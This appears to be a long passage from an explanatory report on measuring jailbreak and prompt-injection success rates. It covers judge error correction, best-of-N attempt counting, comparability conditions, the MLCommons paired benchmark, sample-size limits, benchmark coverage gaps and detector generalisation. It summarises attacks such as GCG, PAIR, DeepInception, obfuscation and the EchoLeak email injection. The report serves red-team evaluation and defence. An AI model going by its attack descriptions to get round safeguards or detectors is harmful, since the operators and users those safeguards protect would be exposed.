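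False alarms matter most when few attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 5%, the two judges in the worked example would report 33% and 19%. Errors can also cancel out. GPT-4o, when given a scale but no criteria, missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms, so its success rate matched the human rate exactly, even though a third of the successes it reported were false alarms.

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for *a*:

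*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both judges in the worked example then give the correct rate of 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because a small denominator magnifies any mistake in the estimates. Reusing the error rates for another model also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models, which was not true of the HarmBench classifier.

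*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of reported successes that are real). This removes false positives but cannot add back successes the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier, it would lower the combined rate for both Llama models from 3.2% to 2.6%, further from the human-judged rate of 4.6%.

### Choosing, validating and reporting a judge

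Testers should write the success rule before they choose a judge. If the attacker wants an agent to take an action, a program that inspects the final state is a better judge than a model that reads the agent's account of what it did. Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases may be enough to measure how often a model refuses, but it cannot distinguish a joke from usable instructions.

Validating a judge requires labelled answers from the same models and attacks as the test. These must include answers the judge rejected, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many successes it missed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when successes are rare. In the data from Wan and colleagues, a judge that rejected every answer would be 95% accurate and would miss all 48 successes.

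A small random sample of rejected answers may contain no missed successes, so testers can label more of the answers on which several judges disagree. The eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, but these included 39 of the 48 successes. Testers should then weight the sample to reflect all the answers. They also need to check some answers on which the judges agree, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. The people who label answers also need relevant knowledge, since a programmer who can tell whether code would work may not recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

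A published result should include the success rule, the judge's version and prompt, any cutoff, and the rule for counting repeated attempts. It should also give the judge's missed successes and false alarms for each model and attack, with the size of the labelled sample. If two models have similar results, Wan and colleagues suggest trying a second judge to see whether the ranking holds.

Testers could apply one rule to every task by asking only whether the attacker achieved their goal, but a success rate of 20% could then mean that a fifth of resumes rose by one place or that a fifth of agents deleted a user's project. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale for agents' actions that accounts for whether an action is reversible, affects another party or expands the agent's privileges. Such a scale distinguishes drafting an email from deleting a project,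 but it has no obvious place for a false diagnosis or an unfair ranking.

A yes-or-no rule also fixes how large a change must be to count. An employer who rejects applicants who fall two points short may care about a five-point rise that Barach's score condition ignores. If a dataset stores the scores with and without the attack, the employer can apply a lower threshold without rerunning the test.

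## Comparing attack success rates between studies

Attack success rates from two studies can measure different things even when the studies define success the same way and use equally accurate judges. For example, one study may give the attacker a single try at each request, and the other several hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that a comparison must meet, and several well-known comparisons fail them.

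### Two conditions for a comparison

An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and two studies may be estimating different ones. Comparing their rates could then be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would not show that the new drug is better. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparison: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each study must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample reduces random error but does not fix a failure of either condition.

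To define the probability, testers need a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion states which responses count as a success for a given request. It is an ideal standard, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, and the judge only approximates it.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for and how often. The seed prompts are a sample from it.
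- The conditions cover the attacker's access, information and resources.

A rule for combining attempts then turns the individual outcomes into one rate.

A comparison can be unfair even when both tests use the same procedure. If developers trained a new model on a benchmark's prompts, its score doesn't measure the same thing as the old model's score. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language. Similarly, no single set of documents would suit both medicine and law.

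### The best of 392 responses against one

The main case in the paper compares GCG with a rival called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The study that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG on an old model, Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

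They had tried 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge ruled on that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and generated a single response with the final suffix. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

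If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the probability that at least one of *K* = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, or about 0.98. The same attack would therefore score about 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation and 1% under the rule for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to try 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during optimisation and count a success if any of them worked.

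They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but they also gave a small chance to many requests that otherwise had almost no chance of succeeding.

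Attacks with the same average success rate can have very different best-of-49 rates. If two requests in ten always succeed and eight never do, both rates are 20%. If each of the ten succeeds on a fifth of attempts, the average is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

For the same reason, the formula above can't convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate for many attempts. It assumes that every goal is equally hard. According to VentureBeat's figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, one injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If every goal had that chance, ten independent attempts would reach 86%. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some goals must have been much harder than others, or the attempts were far from independent.

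*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a conversion that allows for this. It assumes that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is then roughly

1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

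where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small *α* means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, the average request succeeds 10% of the time. The formula gives 82% after 50 attempts, while treating every request as a 10% chance would give 99.5%. Testers who have logged repeated attempts at each request can estimate *α* and *β*, but a reader with one published percentage cannot. The formula also assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

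The number of attempts each attack is allowed can determine which one looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an old model. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fiction, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. An attack that keeps rephrasing the request succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When both attacks had at most five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. The rephrasing attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

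*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a jailbreak only if the judge marks it as harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, though the study used only ten requests. Removing the judge's randomness eliminated the drop, so inconsistent verdicts had caused it. A response that such a judge flags 90% of the time is flagged ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Best-of-392 suits an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, while the ten-verdict rule is meant to screen out lucky successes.

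The same name can also refer to different rules. Some papers use "Top-1" to mean the share of requests on which at least one template works, while others use it to mean the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

### Plain requests with the same number of tries

An attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat a plain request that also gets 50, but testers often give the plain request only one. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on 160 questions. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the attacks had about 50 tries each and the plain questions had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain questions had a 31% success rate.

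Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model each plain question 50 times, at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best attack in *JailbreakRadar* had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage could have come from extra tries.

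The 83% probably overstates how often the model gave real help. It relies on a classifier released with Generation Exploitation. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier in a similar experiment, where they sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, while a search for refusal phrases gave 100% and a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%, because some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

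Even 42% is a large increase from 0%, the success rate under all three automatic judges when the model answered each request once. Repeating a request is therefore itself an attack, and any other attack should outperform it with the same number of tries and the same judge.

### Which version of an attack the rate describes

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and a paper may report only the result for the best ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which one model writes a jailbreak and revises it after seeing the target's answers. The configurations combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of revision, and each was run on 100 requests to the older model Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average across configurations was 39.7%.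 For 88% of requests, at least one configuration succeeded. A paper could report any of these three figures as PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B.

They propose reporting how far the best result is from a typical one:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Bijection learning is an attack that teaches the model a code and then makes the request in that code. The best of 36 configurations succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average was only 16%, which is 80% lower. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the average was 42.5% lower than the best.

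Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that PAIR's three templates complement each other because they work on different requests. However, using three templates also gives the attacker three tries. After three rounds, the individual templates had succeeded on 69%, 55% and 53% of requests, and together they covered 88%. If their successes were independent, they would have covered 93%. Running the best template three times would show how much of the extra coverage comes from variety and how much from repeated tries.

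Settings outside the attack also affect success rates. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) examines eight factors on the attacker's and the target's side in about 354 experiments, and argues for a standard set-up.

### Seed prompts that break no policy

A success rate also depends on whether the requests are harmful. The 160 questions in *JailbreakRadar* are meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered 80% to 94% of the questions in some categories, such as adult content, without any attack. One of these questions asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

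Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for questions on political activities, and took them as a sign that the models did not follow OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten questions in this category with the policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. For example, one asked whether the model could generate policy proposals for a candidate, and Llama 3 replied by asking for more information. With so few valid questions, the success rates cannot support Chu and colleagues' conclusion.

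Harmless questions in a dataset of supposedly harmful ones also bring attacks' success rates closer together. If 30 of 100 questions are harmless and the model answers them all, an attack that never works still has a success rate of at least 30%.

Comparisons between subjects have a related problem, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. A dataset could contain crude requests about crime, which models easily recognise, and subtle ones about hate speech. A higher success rate for hate speech might then reflect only the wording of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests represent what users ask in each area. The result would then describe how often the system fails in use, but not which subject is harder to protect. Researchers comparing medical and legal datasets need the same kind of evidence about where the requests came from.

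### The MLCommons paired design

In a paired test, each request goes to the same system twice, once as written and once under attack, with the same judge for both. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026, which chooses its undisclosed attacks with the taxonomy of mechanisms, works this way. Maple and colleagues ran 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, on eight open-weight systems. Across the eleven attacks in the results, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The resilience gap is the fall in the share of safe responses:

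resilience gap = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

Both rates are percentages of individual responses. They do not measure how many requests would succeed with at least one of the eleven attacks, so the 18.65% is not comparable to a best-of-50 rate.

To select the seed prompts, the team ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses. Within each hazard, they ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers chose 24 from the top 75. This makes the set less likely to include harmless questions and leaves room for attacks to increase the number of unsafe responses. Because the prompts are not a random sample, however, 11.08% is not an estimate of how often these systems fail on harmful requests in general.

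| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses more for violent crimes than for any of the other 10 hazards, but violent crimes still had the third-lowest rate under attack. A developer might want to know how much the attacks added, while someone deciding whether to use a system may care more about the rate under attack.

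Few of the systems had a gap near the average of 7.57 points. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

Low attack success rates could reflect real robustness, misunderstood requests or refusals of anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues suggest that the judge may also have failed to decode some unsafe responses. Sending harmless requests in the same formats would help to separate these explanations. A system that refused them would be reacting to the format, and one that answered with nonsense would not have understood it. The gap measured for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller system, may be too large because the team also used that model to choose attack settings and to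 write the prompts for one attack.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. On a set of 859 responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates applied to the whole test, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, however many were actually unsafe. It flagged only 18.65%, so it must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the test than on the labelled set, which came from only 15 seed prompts. The published error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the results.

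Pairing does not remove this problem, because responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If a judge wrongly flagged 11% of safe responses to plain requests and 19% of safe responses to attacks, it would produce almost the same gap even if every response were safe. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole 7.57-point gap, but how much they explain is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

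They also warn against comparing this gap with the 19.8-point gap in their earlier version. The systems, seed prompts, attacks and judge have all changed, so the smaller gap is not evidence that models have become safer.

### Small samples and rare failures

Even a valid comparison can come down to luck. With 24 seed prompts for a hazard, a system might give no unsafe responses at all. The highest true rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

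(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 11.7%, if the trials are independent. A system with no failures in 24 trials could therefore still fail about one time in nine. The result also gives little reason to rank it above a system with two failures. As Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out, a clean result on a larger test gives a much tighter limit. No failures in 520 trials puts the rate below 0.57%.

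Ranking two models by failure rate takes far more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. The eight test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, which gives them a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that fall. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because differences in prompt difficulty then affect both models' results.

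Rare failures are harder still. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 520 prompts will find nothing 59% of the time. Kaur measures what a clean result is worth by comparing an unacceptable failure rate *p*₁ with an acceptable one *p*₀:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.5% as with a rate of 1%. It is only about 1.3 times as likely with a rate of 0.05% as with a rate of 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish those two rates. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. They can provide good evidence about common failures, but a benchmark of any practical size provides little evidence about very rare ones.

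These calculations depend on counting independent trials, and published totals often exaggerate how many there were. The MLCommons rate of 1.56% for violent crimes comes from 192 responses, three of them unsafe. But eight systems answered the same 24 prompts, and a prompt that fools one system is more likely to fool another. A common correction is

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

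where *m* is the number of responses per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* were 0.3, the 192 responses would be worth about 62 independent ones.

An adaptive attack further reduces the number of independent trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the last answer, has run one trial. To learn much from a failed campaign, testers also need to know how often the procedure succeeds against models with and without the weakness. If it succeeds 90% of the time against models with it and 10% against models without it, one failure shifts the odds ninefold towards the model not having the weakness. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure doesn't change the odds.

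Testers sometimes confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old model, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate a rate of 1.2% per prompt from the card, but they can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

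Repeating a whole test shows how much its success rate varies by chance. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and attack three times with identical settings. The success rates had an average standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Judging by the numbers, these runs were probably very small, so that one extra success could add 10 points or more. The full test of 320 tasks per model should vary less. A 10-point difference between two studies as small as the repeated runs may be due to chance.

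### Deciding whether two published rates may be compared

The following steps put the checks that most often rule out a comparison first.

1. Write down the claim. It might be that one attack is stronger than another, that one model is safer or that one type of document is more exposed. The studies should differ in that respect and match in everything else that could affect the rate.
2. Find out what each rate counts. Check whether the unit is a response, a request or a whole campaign, how many tries the attacker had, and whether one success was enough. If the rules differ, look for published logs and recalculate both rates under the same rule. Without logs, stop here.
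3. Read a sample of the requests or tasks in each study. Check that success would be a real failure, and that neither set is obviously easier.
4. Compare the attacker's access, the model versions and the safeguards. Check whether each paper reports a typical configuration of the attack or the best of many.
5. Compare the success criteria, then look for the judge's error rates on each study's own responses. If they are missing, trust only differences too large for plausible judge errors to explain.
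6. Find the rate without an attack, measured with the same number of tries. If only one study has it, the effects of the attacks cannot be compared.
7. Work out the uncertainty from the number of independent trials. If the difference could easily be chance, report both rates without ranking them.

Watson and colleagues report a success rate of 65.1% for injections into industrial documents, and Liu and colleagues report 61% for injections into papers, resumes, emails and code changes. These similar rates don't necessarily mean that the two groups of documents are about equally vulnerable.

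The models and attacks should match for that claim, but they differ. The 65.1% is an average over five models whose rates range from 10.7% to 89.7%, while the 61% is for GPT-5.6 alone. The attackers also had different goals, such as a falsified record in one study and a favourable review in the other. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker's goal was met 8% of the time without an attack, but Watson and colleagues did not score their runs without injections. The comparison fails at steps 3, 4 and 6, and a larger sample would not help. Testing the claim would require running the same model on both sets of documents, with the same attack template, a request that suits both and a control without the attack.

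## Checking datasets for missing attacks and misleading patterns

Even a fair comparison of two success rates covers only the attacks in the datasets. If neither dataset contains encoded text, for example, the rates don't measure encoded attacks. A dataset can also contain accidental patterns that mislead a detector. If all the harmless texts come from one company's email, the detector may learn to recognise that company's emails instead of attacks. Dataset makers can check for both problems before publishing.

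### A grid of targets and techniques

The team that merged attack names from 932 papers also checked which attacks the main benchmarks leave out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted the 507 attack types in their tree into a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a scheme for listing threats to software:

- A safety bypass makes the model produce harmful text.
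- A hijack makes it take an action, such as running code or calling a tool.
- Exfiltration extracts private information.
- Service disruption makes the system slow, expensive or unreliable.

Each technique corresponds to the defence that would stop it. A model that always ranked instructions correctly would resist instructional attacks, and safety training that resisted social manipulation would stop persuasion. A model that could decode every disguise would resist obfuscation. Safety measures that worked equally well in every medium would stop cross-modal attacks, which use images or sound. A model that never confused outside text with the user's or developer's would resist indirect injections. The last column, model internals, covers attacks on things like activations and word probabilities, which need defences in the architecture.

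The numbers in the table count attack types. The letters show which cells HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
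| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partially covered cells are excluded. Three other jailbreak datasets, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover no additional cells. In Iyer and colleagues' mapping, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and only HarmBench shares none with the others, although they report that the three benchmarks have no cells in common.

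Some published attacks in the untested cells are powerful. One makes a model write up to 46 times as much reasoning while its answers stay correct, so a test that checks only the answers would miss it. Another cuts a service to 1% of its normal throughput with five requests a minute. An attack that lowers the probability of refusal words succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 69% for GCG.

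Adding new attacks to existing benchmarks would fill some of these gaps. Testing for service disruption also requires new measurements, such as the time, cost and number of tokens per request. Many attacks on model internals require access that prompt-only tests do not provide.

### How much the count depends on the grid

The percentage of filled cells depends on how researchers draw the grid. If partial coverage counts, the three benchmarks cover three of the four targets (75%) and five of the six techniques (83%), but only 25% of the combinations of target and technique. Splitting either list more finely would lower that figure further. The empty service-disruption row is a more dependable finding than the percentage. As Iyer and colleagues point out, merging techniques could never fill that row, because none of the six benchmarks tests any attack of that kind.

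The cells also differ in importance. Coverage looks much better when measured by the share of attack types, because the six filled cells contain about 80% of them. The researchers reject this measure because the number of published attacks reflects research interest, not danger. Their objection is fair, but counting every cell once assumes that all 24 matter equally, which is no easier to defend. For example, steering an agent through its activations requires access to a deployed model's internals, which few attackers have. A developer could instead weight the cells by who might attack the system and how much harm a successful attack would do.

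Some placements are uncertain too. The grid lists no attack types for exfiltration by indirect injection, and the researchers describe this cell as absent from the literature, yet two of their benchmarks test it. They placed attack types and agent benchmarks by different procedures, which may explain the mismatch. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, it chose the same target for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%. A hidden line that raises a resume's score produces neither forbidden text nor an action by an agent, so it has no obvious place in the grid, and a grid for hiring would need another row.

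All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024. Across all public benchmarks, at most 18 cells are empty, because including more benchmarks could not increase that number. The researchers instead call their result a lower bound on the gap in public testing.

### Construction classes in benchmarks and real attacks

Damianakis and Psounis ran a similar audit using PIAtlas's six construction classes. They count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates contain it. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class for some of their sources. Researchers often use the first four sources to evaluate defences for agents.

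| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
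| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Email competition | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The four agent benchmarks each cover two to four attack classes, and none has a template that changes the model's role or situation. AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four, but they contain only four obfuscated templates between them and would each cover three classes without those. A defence that does well on one of these benchmarks may still be weak against the classes that benchmark lacks.

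AgentDojo's measured coverage also depends heavily on the axis used to classify attacks. It covers four of the six PIAtlas classes but only two of the 24 cells in the other grid, where all AgentDojo attacks count as indirect injections, whether they persuade the model or imitate a trusted source.

The last row comes from LLMail-Inject, the competition in which people attacked an email assistant and could revise their attacks in response to its defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the sampled templates, compared with 5% of those in the benchmarks. Part of this gap comes from Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the benchmark templates and has no obfuscation. Without it, the benchmark figure would be about 9%.

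The 69% may not apply elsewhere, because the data come from one competition about one kind of application. Its defences included classifiers that looked for injections, and obfuscation is an obvious way to get past a classifier, so attackers facing another defence might use it less. The 69% also shows what people tried, not what worked, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this competition and one other achieved their goal. Comparing how often obfuscation appears in successful and failed submissions would help show whether it works, and the researchers' corpus keeps success labels where the organisers released them. For now, the competition is a good reason to include obfuscated attacks in tests of filtered systems, but not to make them two thirds of every test.

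Real incidents look more like the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis found instruction manipulation in all 13 of their disclosed incidents, which date from 2024 to 2026, and structural spoofing in five. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation in one. EchoLeak used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The email's instructions addressed the human recipient, which helped them get past a classifier. Another attack put a plain command in a source-code comment to make GitHub Copilot run the attacker's code, and a documented variant used invisible characters.

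Thirteen cases are too few to estimate how often attackers use obfuscation, and the set over-represents systems with access to tools. People who disclose a vulnerability may stop at the first simple attack that works. Neither audit measures delivery well, although many of these attacks depended on it. A benchmark that always puts the injection in plain view could cover all six classes and still miss what made the real attacks effective.

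### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Full coverage does not guarantee that a detector learns to recognise attacks. A detector scores how likely each input is to be an attack. If every attack in a collection came from a password-guessing game and every harmless text came from the Enron emails, a detector could classify the whole collection correctly just by learning to recognise Enron emails.

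Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack *a* gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen harmless text *b*, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(*s*(*a*) > *s*(*b*)) + ½ P(*s*(*a*) = *s*(*b*))

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

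In ordinary cross-validation, testers mix all the datasets and split the mixture into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth and repeat until each part has served as the test. Texts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this overlap. For each dataset *D*ᵢ, testers calculate

resultᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

where *f*₋ᵢ is a detector that they trained on every dataset except *D*ᵢ, and *M* is the measure, such as accuracy.

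In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two methods on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear classifiers that took a language model's internal activations as input.

| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, ordinary validation | AUC, leaving out each dataset | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
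| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The printed scores for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points. The drop also varied by dataset. With Llama, leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it by between 1.2 and 25.4 points.

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its text correctly. This can explain only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both.

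Leaving out each dataset in turn produces a different detector, and the combined AUC compares one detector's scores for attacks with another's scores for harmless texts. If the detectors' scores are scaled differently, the combined AUC falls even if each detector ranks its own texts well. The accuracy figures don't depend on such comparisons, and they also show large gaps.

### Why a new dataset is harder

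Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. With the raw activations that the main detectors used, accuracy was 89.1%. Both results show that the information needed to recognise a dataset was available, but they do not prove that the detectors relied on it.

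Fomin tried to remove that information in two further experiments. Deleting 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer cannot simply delete the dataset information. None of the seven fixes Fomin tried raised performance on new datasets by more than 0.7 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

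Unfamiliar attacks in new datasets probably explain some of the gap, since leaving out a whole category of attack lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points. But results varied widely within a category. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama detector caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when it had not trained on them. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the detector for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

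AUC covers every threshold, so it can hide how a detector performs at the one a company uses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released detectors so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. At those thresholds, the share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97% across kinds of attack. The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that neural detectors did best on the main tests, but that a simpler word-based model was competitive on a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

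### Medical, legal, financial and code text

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether detectors trained mostly on general prompts also work on specialised text. For each of four fields, they collected 250 harmless texts from a public source and had GPT-4o-mini write 250 injections in the field's vocabulary. The table compares DistilBERT, a small neural language model, with a classifier that uses weighted counts of words and word pairs. The DistilBERT figures average five training runs.

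| Field | DistilBERT: false alarms | DistilBERT: attacks caught | Word counts: false alarms | Word counts: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

Both detectors flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, though DistilBERT's figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points between training runs. DistilBERT also missed more than half of the attacks in code, while the simpler classifier caught most of them. These failures need different fixes, and an average over the four fields would hide them.

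The harmless legal texts all come from cases before the European Court of Human Rights, so the result may not apply to contracts. GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased all the harmless prompts in the training data, while the harmless specialised texts came from outside sources. A detector could mistake the difference in style for a sign of attack. But the medical and financial texts also came from outside sources and caused few false alarms, so paraphrasing alone cannot explain the legal result.

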